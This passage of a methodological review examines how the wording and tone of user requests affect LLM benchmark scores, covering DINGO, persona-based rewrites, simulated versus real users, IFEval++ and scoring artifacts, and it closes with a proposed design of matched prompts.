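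The mixture also seems to conflict with the first step's stated aim of preventing unrealistic instructions. If no user in the sample had written an instruction that was both role-play and impatient, the formula would still give about 13 such items (0.25%).

The formula assumes that both examples come from the whole pool of seeds, but in the worked example both concern mathematics, as does the target. If the procedure always draws examples from the same branch of the tree, the formula holds within each branch, but the labels vary with the task. For instance, people asking for code may give more commands than people asking for a poem, so a low average for command could reflect the difficulty of coding.

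### About three items per combination

DINGO has 104 tasks, five styles and three attitudes, which makes 1,560 combinations. Its 5,026 items average 3.2 per combination, before any division by language, but rare combinations have far fewer. In the invented example, 15 items are both role-play and impatient, so at least 89 of the 104 tasks have no such item.

Pooling the tasks makes the scores more precise, but not enough to detect small effects of attitude. If a judge marked each item as pass or fail and a model passed about half, the 95% confidence interval for its score on 15 items would extend about 25 points either side. Even if the three attitudes were equally common, with about 1,675 items each, the interval for the difference between two of them would extend 3.4 points either side. The clearest effect of rudeness in the politeness experiments was 1.9 points, on Llama 4 Scout's humanities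 answers.

The same number of items could support much better comparisons. A tester could write 335 requests, about three per task, and word each one in all 15 combinations of style and attitude, for a total of 5,025. Every combination would then contain the same requests, so differences in difficulty would cancel out. The tester would need a reliable way to reword a request without changing what it asks for.

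### Changing the wording without changing the request

Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) made the largest recent attempt at this kind of rewording in *PersonaFactory*. They wanted to create varied training data rather than a test, but a tester would need much the same rewriting step. They started from existing conversations, some real and some synthetic, and matched each to one of 743,010 invented users. A model then rewrote the user's messages in that person's voice. This produced about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages.

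Each invented user has a background, such as age, job and native language, and a separate description of how they write. Seven fields cover capital letters, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations, typing errors, message structure, and greetings and sign-offs. DINGO has no such fields. A label such as "impatient" names an attitude, but GPT-4 has to infer from two examples how such a person types.

To test whether separate fields help, Doan and colleagues had a model rewrite the same real messages twice for the same invented user, once with the fields and once with a style description of one or two sentences. An LLM judge gave a usable verdict on 433 pairs. The fields matched the user's style better in 60% of them, and the short description did in 33%. Each method preserved the request in 92% of cases. Three judges from outside the project also favoured the fields.

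Doan and colleagues also compared their format with the formats of two earlier projects, using 800 prompts:

| Information about the user | Length in words | Style adopted | Request preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| PersonaHub format, with no description of writing style | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| SynthPAI format, with writing style described in prose | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
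| PersonaFactory format | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

Telling the model who the user is hardly changes the wording. The model needs a description of how the user writes, but the more it adopts that style, the more often it damages the request. The format with separate fields is longer and contains more information than the prose format, so this comparison alone can't show that separate fields are better. When Doan and colleagues gave both formats the same content and length, the two did about equally well on style, but the separate fields preserved the request more often and produced more natural messages.

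Overall, the judge found that 96.6% of rewrites preserved the request, 67.1% adopted the style and 64.9% did both. The 96.6% figure is too high for a test of wording, because the judge was lenient about added details. In a stricter check for anything added, dropped or changed, only about three in four messages made exactly the same request.

The lenient check can miss changes to the task itself, as it can with one rewrite of a prompt for a free-verse poem about dark matter, black holes, the life of stars and our own place in the universe. The rewrite, in the voice of a young Vietnamese factory worker, keeps most of this but leaves out our place in the universe and adds a comparison with watching a phone-repair video. A poem that never mentions humanity would satisfy the rewrite but not the original, so the two prompts don't match. If a quarter of the rewrites in a test had changes like these,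 researchers couldn't safely attribute a small difference in scores to wording.

Doan and colleagues take some precautions that would suit a test. They hide code, web addresses, numbers and quoted text from the model during rewriting, put them back afterwards, and try again if the model loses any. This would reduce the risk of a rewritten task lacking a file name or booking number. They also do not rewrite prompts that demand an exact format.

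The program also discards any rewrite less than half as long as the original, since it has probably lost some of the content. But this check can also exclude good rewrites, because a curt user might well turn a chatty 40-word request into 12 words without losing anything. The rule may partly explain why the rewrites barely shrank for users who write short messages, although they grew longer for users who write long ones. A tester who wanted DINGO's concise style would have to replace the rule with a check on content.

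### Whether the rewrites pass for real messages

The rewrites almost always followed an instruction about emoji but followed instructions about punctuation and capital letters only moderately well. Greetings, slang and emoji appeared several times more often in the rewrites than in real messages. Making quirks optional, with a 25% chance per message, didn't reliably help. Limiting each message to two such markers did, but Doan and colleagues had already produced the collection without that limit.

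In a blind test, expert readers took 59% of the rewrites for human writing. They told rewrites from real messages with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. These figures are rough because they come from only 11 sets of responses, covering nine languages. LLM judges did no better than chance and called 83–89% of the rewrites human. But a classifier trained for the task could tell the rewrites from the real messages they were based on.

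The classifier's success matters because a model under test could also react to patterns that people overlook. If the model did better on the rewrites, that might be because they resemble the machine-written text in its training data. Rewriting also made synthetic messages more varied and closer to real typing, but it made real messages somewhat less varied. A tester who already has real messages may therefore lose variety by having a model reword them.

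### How simulated users differ from people

For most items in DINGO, GPT-4 had to invent the request as well as its wording, which is closer to simulating a user than to rewriting a user's request. Three studies have compared simulated users with people in similar situations.

For *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from GPT models simulating users with 85 different profiles. Both groups asked a chatbot for help planning a trip, a meal, a present or a course of study.

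The other two studies used customer-service tasks from τ-bench. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the shopping tasks to compare GPT-4o as the customer with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Zhou and colleagues, cited earlier for finding that simulated users are less accusatory, compared 451 people with 31 models on 165 shopping and airline tasks.

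All three found that the simulated users were more polite:

| Study | Measure | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Conversations that GPT-4o labelled polite | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Polite messages, with GPT-4o as the user | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Messages with a word such as "please" or "sorry" | 39.2% | 19.9% |

Counting messages gives a two- or threefold gap, while labelling whole conversations gives a gap of more than twentyfold. The participants' roles also differed. Those in the planning study were using a chatbot, and 95.2% of their conversations were labelled "neutral". Those in the other two studies were playing customers, and people may be more courteous to something that resembles a shop assistant.

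The direction of the gap is well supported, though. Seshadri and colleagues divided their participants into nine groups by age, dialect and country, and the share of polite messages ranged only from 15.6% to 24.0% across the groups. The simulated user's share was well outside that range.

Simulated users differ from people in more than politeness. In the planning study, simulated users wrote an average of 178 tokens per turn and people wrote 37. Simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25.1% for people, and promised to follow the chatbot's advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6% for people. Zhou and colleagues found that 29.0% of people's messages were short, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Like the rewrites that barely shrank, this suggests that models have particular trouble writing like someone who puts little effort into typing.

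Wang and colleagues' comparison is slightly uneven. The simulated users had only 22 task descriptions, while the people had 79, and the simulated profiles included personalities such as "Compassionate, patient, nurturing", which could encourage courtesy. GPT-4o also assigned most of the labels, though its politeness labels matched a manual check 99.5% of the time. These flaws are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 99.8% versus 4.7%.

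### Effects on the scores

The choice of model to play the user can change a test's result. Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as the agent, completed 67.0% of the shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. These gaps are larger than most measured effects of tone, so a test written by one model could partly measure that model's writing habits.

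Simulated users also represented some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues compared the agent's success rates with simulated users and with real people across six levels of difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4%) than with the first (50.6%), and the difference remained after accounting for age, education and experience with AI. Wording may be part of the cause, but the researchers grouped people by how they described their everyday English, not by what they typed in the test.

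Seshadri and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of telling the simulated user to be less polite, asking for at most one or two polite expressions per conversation. The agent's success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. They conclude that the results are sensitive to the prompt, but the experiment lacks a control. They set each task's level from only five runs, so one different outcome was enough to change it, and repeating the runs with the original prompt would probably have moved several tasks too.

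The remedy also had mixed effects on realism. The gap between simulated users and people shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but grew by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt to correct the faults they had found, some of the simulated users' habits moved closer to people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Methods that don't rely on prompts, such as TraitBasis, can hold a trait more steadily, but the trait may still be unrealistic.

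Naming a group may leave the wording unchanged. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer an Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian name and home city, they saw no obvious difference in the language. Yet the match with real participants improved by 7.9 points for India and worsened by 8.6 for Kenya. A tester who looked only at the scores might think the Kenyan label had changed how the simulated customer wrote.

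### Checking DINGO's wording

None of these studies tested DINGO's procedure, which has an advantage over a bare instruction because it gives GPT-4 two real conversations each time. The sample item in Gu and colleagues' repository suggests that these examples don't always help enough. It begins "Planning a road trip along the scenic coast of California", then mentions "photo-worthy spots" and "must-see stops". The clipped sentences read like a busy user's, but the vocabulary is closer to a travel brochure. One would expect this mixture when a model that usually writes politely and at length imitates someone brief, though some people do write like this and one item proves little.

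Anyone with the dataset could check this more thoroughly by having annotators who don't know the target labels label a few hundred of its user messages and an equal number from ShareGPT. If impatient messages were much rarer in DINGO than in ShareGPT, GPT-4 had probably softened them, since the sampling alone keeps each label as common as it was among the seeds. Comparing message lengths would show whether GPT-4 had also made the concise users wordier.

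## Why vary the wording as well as the task

Gu and colleagues built DINGO on the view that a benchmark should vary how users ask as well as what they ask for. They don't set out the argument in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People word the same request in different ways.
2. Benchmarks use a narrow range of wording.
3. When the task stays the same, a change of wording changes a model's score.
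4. The change comes from the model's answers and not from the way the test scores them.
5. Therefore, a score from one wording is a poor estimate of how well the model does in use.

The claims about people and benchmarks are fairly easy to defend, but those about scores are harder because most experiments change something else along with the wording.

### How people word their requests

People word their messages differently even when working on the same tasks. In Seshadri and colleagues' shopping tasks, about a fifth of messages contained a word such as "please" or "sorry".

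Wording also depends on who the user thinks is reading. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to an LLM assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each message from 1 to 5 on six dimensions:

| Dimension | Messages to people, compared with messages to the assistant | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and fluency | +5.3% | Yes |
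| Politeness and formality | +14.5% | Yes |
| Variety of vocabulary | +1.4% | Yes, narrowly |
| Useful information | −0.5% | No |
| Clarity of the request | −0.5% | No |
| Strength of emotion | −0.9% | No |

Customers gave people and the assistant about the same information, but took more care over manners and grammar with people. The size of the gap is hard to judge because the percentages compare average scores, which Zhang and Yu don't publish as the data is private. A 14.5% difference is about 0.3 points if the lower average is 2, and about 0.6 if it is 4. The customers also weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may have had different problems.

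Wording also changes over time. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, labelled 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Their scheme distinguishes "Translate the song", "Can you translate this song?", "I need this song translated", the fragment "translate song", and song lyrics pasted in with no instruction. Between the two years, prompts became more indirect and fragmentary, and fewer contained polite expressions. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from prompts that name the requested action to prompts that leave it implied.

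Part of that change could come from the larger share of follow-up messages in the 2025 sample, which made up 58.3% of prompts compared with 53.8% in 2023. Follow-up messages are more likely to leave things out because they can rely on what came before. But a 4.5-point difference in their share can explain at most 4.5 of the 14.9 points, so most of the change must have another cause.

Different kinds of user also have different writing habits. *RealSWE* (2026) examines 718 requests that programmers wrote to coding agents. The most common style was casual, imperative and confident. Collecting these requests took a lot of filtering, because some text recorded as user messages was not written by users. Anyone who labels chat logs could have the same problem and measure the tone of text that a program generated.

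### What benchmarks leave out

Most well-known benchmarks use a narrow range of wording. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard tests such as MMLU measure correctness rather than sensitivity to wording, and that developers often don't mention this sensitivity when they announce a model. Only three of the 36 instruction-following benchmarks that Dong and colleagues surveyed deal with small differences between similar prompts.

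The same survey describes two exceptions. WildIFEval has nearly 12,000 requests from real users of a public chatbot site, and RealInstruct has 302 from ShareGPT, which is also the source of DINGO's seeds. The wording in these tests should be about as varied as it was on those sites.

Collections of real requests, such as WildIFEval, lack the same request in more than one wording. If a model does badly on curt messages in WildIFEval, the curtness may be the cause, or curt users may ask for harder things. Real requests are good for estimating overall performance, but not for isolating the effect of wording. CoDI-Eval, another benchmark in the survey, rewrites its instructions to make them more diverse, but according to Dong and colleagues it doesn't examine how the versions of a prompt relate to each other.

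### DINGO's comparison with plain questions

Gu and colleagues found that, in four subcategories, four models scored lower on DINGO's items than on the original plain versions of the same questions. They published the result as a chart without exact scores, and concluded that a model may do well with one mode of expression but not with others.

Several problems described earlier could lower DINGO scores relative to scores on the plain questions. Some DINGO items add a constraint or an extra turn, the models may have seen the plain questions in training, and the mathematics grading criteria give credit for explanation even when the user has asked for none.

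The result therefore shows that DINGO's items are harder than the plain questions, but not that their phrasing makes them harder. The agreement among four models adds little evidence that phrasing is the cause, because they all answered the same items and an added constraint would have affected all four.

The published data might allow a better comparison. The sample item in the repository contains both the plain question and the DINGO conversation, so anyone could compare the two versions using only the items with one turn and no added constraint. If the gap disappeared, the added turns and constraints would probably be the cause.

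Zhang and Yu tested this more indirectly. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to recognise what customers want, using 13,000 messages that customers had sent to human agents. They then tested it on 1,357 messages sent to an LLM assistant. Adding two rewritten copies of the training messages, one terse and one elaborate, raised accuracy by 2.9% in relative terms. Training on only the terse copies lowered it by 2.6%, although these were meant to resemble the test messages.

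They credit the variety of styles for the improvement, but the mixed training set was also three times as large, so some of the gain may come from extra training. A set with two more rewrites in the original style would have controlled for this. The terse rewrites may also have lost information. In their example, a request to help find good flights and hotels for a trip to Paris becomes "paris next month. flights hotels?"

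Rewording the customers' messages at test time didn't help either. When Claude rewrote them to resemble messages to human agents, accuracy fell by 1.9%. If unfamiliar wording were the main difficulty, accuracy should have risen. Zhang and Yu suggest that the rewriting removed subtle clues about what the customer wanted.

### Twelve hundred rewordings of each prompt

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive attempt to vary style while keeping the content fixed, in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*. They selected 100 characters, such as a badminton coach and a museum educator, from PersonaHub, a large collection of character descriptions. They gave each one 12 variations in age, education, native language, or gender and sexual identity. A model then rewrote test material in the voice of each of the 1,200 personas. They also included a version in standard American English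 to measure how much damage rewriting does by itself.

They ran ten open models on three benchmarks. CoQA asks questions about a passage, CosmosQA tests common sense with multiple-choice questions about a short text, and DS-1000 asks for data-science code. They then compared the highest-scoring quarter of personas with the lowest-scoring quarter.

Truong and colleagues give the average gaps between these groups as 20, 11 and 28 "percentage points". The caption of the chart they refer to describes its figures as relative changes, and the scores of their example model, Qwen3 32B, show that this must be right:

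| Benchmark | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (similarity to the reference answer, out of 100) | 14 | 12 | 2 | 14% |
| CosmosQA (accuracy) | 78% | 73% | 5 | 6% |
| DS-1000 (accuracy) | 18% | 12% | 6 | 33% |

A model that scores 18% can't lose 28 percentage points. The real differences are much smaller than the text suggests, though five or six points would still be a large effect of wording.

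The way they chose the groups also inflates the gap. They sorted the personas by score and compared the top with the bottom, which would produce a gap even if the personas made no difference. With normally distributed scores, chance alone would put the best quarter about 2.5 standard deviations above the worst. For 1,000 coding problems and 15% accuracy, that could be as much as three percentage points, or half of what Qwen3 32B lost. Choosing the groups on one half of the questions and comparing them on the other half would remove this bias.

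Chance can't explain everything, because different models tended to struggle with the same personas. The correlation between models was 0.84 on CoQA and 0.44 on DS-1000, although it was only 0.07 on CosmosQA. So something about the rewritten CoQA passages affected the models. But the cause could be lost details, which would affect all the models in the same way, and the published example has lost several. In the voice of one of the worst-scoring personas, an iPad becomes a tablet, Shanghai becomes China and last October becomes "a while back".

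These losses affect the score. A question about when the daughter bought the house would no longer have an answer. A model that answered "a tablet" would be right about the rewritten passage, but its answer would share no word with the reference answer, "iPad". Truong and colleagues had a model check that the answers were still in the text, but they kept any passage in which at least 75% of the questions were answerable. They say that a stricter filter made no meaningful difference, which is somewhat reassuring.

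That example also rewords only the passage, not the question, so it tests how well a model reads informal prose more than how well it follows an informal instruction. DS-1000 comes closer to testing instructions because it rewrites the description of the coding problem itself.

Simple language probably doesn't explain the low scores on CoQA, because the lowest-scoring personas wrote at about an eighth-grade reading level, close to that of the original passages. The highest-scoring personas wrote at an 11th- to 12th-grade level. The pattern among personas still deserves follow-up. Fourteen personas were in the worst quarter on all three benchmarks for at least six of the ten models, and nine of them were variations described as having less than a high-school education. If real users with little education get worse answers, an average over all users would hide it.

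### Passing every version of a prompt

Dong and colleagues get around much of the scoring problem by starting from IFEval, where a program checks each answer. For their benchmark, IFEval++, they had a model write nine variants of each of the 541 prompts. Take a request for a blog post about sleep in at least 400 words:

- Three variants rephrase the request and keep the 400-word minimum.
- Three add another constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original constraint.
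- Three change the constraint or the task, for example to around 450 words.

Only the rephrasings leave both the task and the constraints unchanged. The researchers used a second model to find faulty variants, and it caught 898 of the 900 they had deliberately spoiled.

They score the results with a measure called reliable@k. A model gets credit for an item only if it passes all *k* versions of the prompt, and reliable@k is the share of items for which it does. With one version, this is ordinary accuracy. These are the results for GPT-5, the best of the 46 models, next to what one would expect if its failures were independent:

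| Versions that GPT-5 must pass | Result | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4% | 84.6% |
| Original and three with an added constraint | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| Original and three with a changed constraint or task | 88.7% | 84.6% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 65.8% |

The last column assumes that every version is as easy as the original. The chance of passing all four versions is then 0.959⁴, or 84.6%, and the chance of passing all ten is 0.959¹⁰, or 65.8%. GPT-5 did better than this, which means its failures cluster on certain items. Some constraints are harder than others. For six strong models, average accuracy on prompts that require capital letters throughout was 79.7%, and 38.7% of those items passed in all ten versions. For prompts that ask for a title, the figures were 99.1% and 96.0%.

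The calculation also shows that part of the fall from 95.9% to 78.4% comes from the measure, because reliable@k falls as *k* grows even if no version is harder than any other. If a model passes 95 of 100 requests in each of two wordings, but fails different requests in each, it passes both versions of only 90 requests.

Dong and colleagues ran a useful control for this. They gave four models the original prompt ten times, with some randomness in the replies, and counted the items that passed every time:

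| Model | Original, once | Original, ten times | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

More than half of the fall for the three smaller models, and about a third for Llama 3.3, appears even when the prompt doesn't change. The control isn't exact, because the replies to the ten different versions were generated without randomness, but it shows how far the headline figure can fall just because a model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

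The rest of the fall is also not all due to wording, since six of the nine variants change or add a constraint. On the original prompt and its three rephrasings, Llama 3.3 passed all four versions of 88.9% of the items. Repeating the original prompt four times would probably give a figure between 85.6% and 92.1%, so 88.9% is about what would be expected from repetition alone. With an added constraint, the figure was 80.0%. Llama 3.3 therefore seems to have had little trouble with the rephrasings and much more with the added constraints.

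### Whether the scoring is to blame

Early research found much larger effects of wording than these. Sadrieh (2026) reviews this work in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting details, such as spacing and capital letters, and found gaps of up to 76 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that different paraphrases changed which models performed best. They and others have recommended testing each task with several prompts (multi-prompt evaluation).

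Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from crude scoring. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options instead of reading a written answer, and these probabilities can shift when the option labels change from letters to numbers. Other tests look for exact wording and reject correct answers phrased differently.

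They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers both by program and with an LLM judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when the program scored it, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was only 0.5. (They also give a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but 12 scores spread over 17 points would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

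The order of the models became more stable as well. This table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order:

| Benchmark | Program | Judge, same models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The result for MATH suggests that the quality of the scoring matters more than whether a program or a model does it. The program for that benchmark recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and it was as stable as the judge. On GPQA Diamond, however, a correlation of 0.50 means the order of those four models still depended a good deal on the template.

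Steady total scores can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. These changes are real, since people had read the answers, but they largely cancel out in the total score.

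The strongest early evidence for an effect of wording on scores is therefore unreliable, but some of the effect remains under better scoring. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports a similar conclusion for tests that score by probability. Rating each answer option by its best paraphrase, instead of only its original phrasing, narrows the score gaps between versions of ARC by 1.5–2.5 points. The effect of phrasing also appears in open models with 70 billion parameters or more.

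None of this tests tone. Hua and colleagues' templates change the instructions and the layout, but not whether the user sounds polite or rushed. The user's tone might also influence an LLM judge's verdict. The nearest evidence comes from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), in which a measure of leniency fell from 81.3% to 52.4% when the judge received longer and more detailed directions, although accuracy on clear-cut cases stayed high. That makes it plausible that a courteous or rude request could shift a borderline verdict too.

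A researcher can easily check whether a request's tone affects the judge by having it grade the same answer twice, once after the polite version of the request and once after the curt one. Since the answer is the same, any consistent difference in the grades must come from the judge. Showing the judge the same plain request every time avoids the problem.

Program checks such as IFEval's don't measure tone, but a request's tone can still affect their results. A chatty request may lead the model to open with a chatty line, and the strict check that Dong and colleagues use can fail an answer because of that line. Comparing the strict score with IFEval's loose score, which allows for such lines, would show how often this happens.

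### Small averages and stable rankings

If the changes in individual answers cancel out, it isn't obvious that one wording gives a poor estimate. Let *A*<sub>w</sub> be a model's average score with wording *w*, and *u*<sub>w</sub> the share of real messages that use that wording. The model's score in use is then

*S* = Σ *u*<sub>w</sub> *A*<sub>w</sub>

If a benchmark tests only the plain wording, with score *A*₀, its error is

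*A*₀ − *S* = Σ *u*<sub>w</sub> (*A*₀ − *A*<sub>w</sub>)

The error depends only on the averages, so a wording that makes a model fail on 50 requests and succeed on 50 others adds nothing to it.

The measured effects of ordinary politeness are close to zero, which weakens the argument for varying tone. A benchmark without "please" therefore estimates the average for polite users quite well. Sadrieh's results may explain why averages change so little. Across four models, the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results for each example. Phrasings were rarely best or worst for every example, so none had a consistent advantage.

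The case for varying the wording is stronger when the wording changes average performance. Shim and colleagues found that an impatient user can lower an agent's success rate even after supplying all the details. Small models also do much worse in Hindi than in English. The case therefore has to be made separately for each label and can't rest on a general claim that models are sensitive to phrasing.

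Changes in individual results also matter for some purposes, even when they cancel out in the average. A company that uses a model to process insurance claims would want two customers with the same claim to get the same decision, and a good average doesn't guarantee that. For this purpose, reliable@k is a better measure than accuracy, provided that the tester also reports how often the model fails when the same prompt is repeated.

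A related objection is that wording hardly affects which model is best. Truong and colleagues found that most of their ten models moved only one or two places in the ranking. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give in to a user's pressure, also reports stable overall trends, although its results for individual challenges agreed only moderately across three phrasings. Someone who only needs to choose between a strong model and a weak one can probably ignore wording.

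Rankings of closely matched models are less stable. Truong and colleagues estimated that changing the personas could move a model by as many as 19 places on the DS-1000 leaderboard. That estimate is too high, because they changed one model's score and kept the others fixed, whereas new wording would affect every model. Dong and colleagues measured all the models on the same prompts. Gemma 3 27B was 17th of 26 open models on the original IFEval and 7th when it had to pass all ten versions. Some of that rise may come from how it handles new constraints. Even a stable ranking doesn't show how many requests will fail, since every model can do worse in use than in the test.

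### Newer models

Sensitivity to wording may also be declining. In IFEval++, requiring a model to pass all ten versions of a prompt lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 54.7% relative to its ordinary accuracy, compared with 18.3% for GPT-5. Giving models more room to reason usually made them more reliable too, though it made Qwen3 32B less reliable.

More recently, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examined how models choose between protecting a living being and protecting an object, such as when rain falls on a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 prompts, two judges checked the rewrites, and 262 passed. Four recent models showed no statistically reliable change in their choices with the reworded prompts.

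This comparison is well designed, because the researchers rejected faulty rewrites without looking at how the tested models had answered. It is good evidence that careful paraphrasing no longer affects strong models much. But the rewrites are all in natural, neutral English, and the experiment measures a preference rather than the ability to follow instructions, so it provides little evidence about the effects of fragments, impatience or a change of language.

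Huang and Zhang's results for doubt are similar, since GPT-6 Astra almost never changed its verdict under pressure. However, the newest model in the IFEval++ results is GPT-5, from 2025. We can't assume that today's best models have all the weaknesses of the models in these experiments, or none of them.

### A design that separates the effects

A convincing test needs to rule out the explanations that keep recurring in this research, namely added constraints, lost details, different requests, chance and the scoring. Matched prompts deal with most of them. Here is how a set might look for one request, with one feature changed at a time:

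| Version | Message above the article |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Summarise this article in under 100 words." |
| Plain, repeated | "Summarise this article in under 100 words." |
| Polite marker | "Please summarise this article in under 100 words." |
| Question | "Can you summarise this article in under 100 words?" |
| Fragment | "summary of this article, under 100 words" |
| Time pressure | "Summarise this article in under 100 words. I'm in a hurry." |

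Repeating the prompt unchanged shows how often the verdict changes by chance. If 6% of requests change between pass and fail when the prompt stays the same, and 7% change when it is rewritten as a fragment, the rewrite has had very little effect. The comparison is only fair if both sets of runs use the same amount of randomness.

Each feature also needs several phrasings because, as the early politeness experiments showed, one polite sentence can differ more from another polite sentence than from a plain one. Before any model answers a set, two people should check whether any answer would suit one version but not another. They should discard the sets that fail, or repair and recheck them.

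Other researchers have built parts of this design. *RealSWE* lets a researcher choose the task, the information in the request and the linguistic style separately, though its own benchmark uses only one style. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) sorts prompt changes by linguistic type, such as vocabulary or sentence structure, and applies them across 120 tasks and five models. Either approach would let a tester identify which change caused a difference in results.

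Changing one feature at a time misses combinations. In the ECom-Bench experiment, impatience made no difference to GPT-4o when the customer was already vague, so the effects of two features don't always add up. A few common pairs, such as fragments with time pressure, would be worth including.

Results should be reported separately for each label, as a difference from the plain version with a confidence interval based on the number of requests. A precise estimate needs more requests than most of these experiments used. If 10% of requests change verdict when reworded, half in each direction, then 1,000 matched requests give a 95% interval of about two percentage points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to one point takes about 3,800 requests.

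Someone who wants a single figure can then weight the scores by how often users write in each way. These scores and shares are invented, and for simplicity each message counts under only one heading:

| Wording | Score | Share of real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain or question | 90% | 40% |
| Polite | 90% | 15% |
| Fragment | 84% | 35% |
| Time pressure | 88% | 10% |

The weighted score is 0.40 × 90 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.35 × 84 + 0.10 × 88 = 87.7%. A test with only the plain wording would overestimate performance by 2.3 points, mostly because of fragments.

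The shares should come from conversations with an AI system, because Zhang and Yu's customers wrote differently to people than to AI. They should also come from the product in question where possible. Users who share their chats publicly may not be typical, and programmers' habits are a poor guide to how patients write to a medical assistant. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) lists things to record about real users, including register, emotional tone, length, politeness and the grammatical form of the request. Ideally, each task would have its own shares, since people may ask for code more bluntly than for advice.

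The shares also go out of date, but this may have little effect on the weighted score. If fragments became 14.9 points more common at the expense of plain requests, matching the largest shift Šekrst and Karlić found over two years, the score in the example would fall by only 0.9 points. The differences in score between wordings are more likely to need updating, because they can change with each new model.

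The main drawback of varying the wording is the number of replies it requires. IFEval++ already needs ten times as many as IFEval, and testing several phrasings for each of five or six features would need even more. With a limited budget, it is better to test two features on thousands of requests than ten features on a few hundred. Fragments and time pressure would be sensible choices for an English-language assistant, since fragments are becoming more common and impatience has some of the clearest measured effects.
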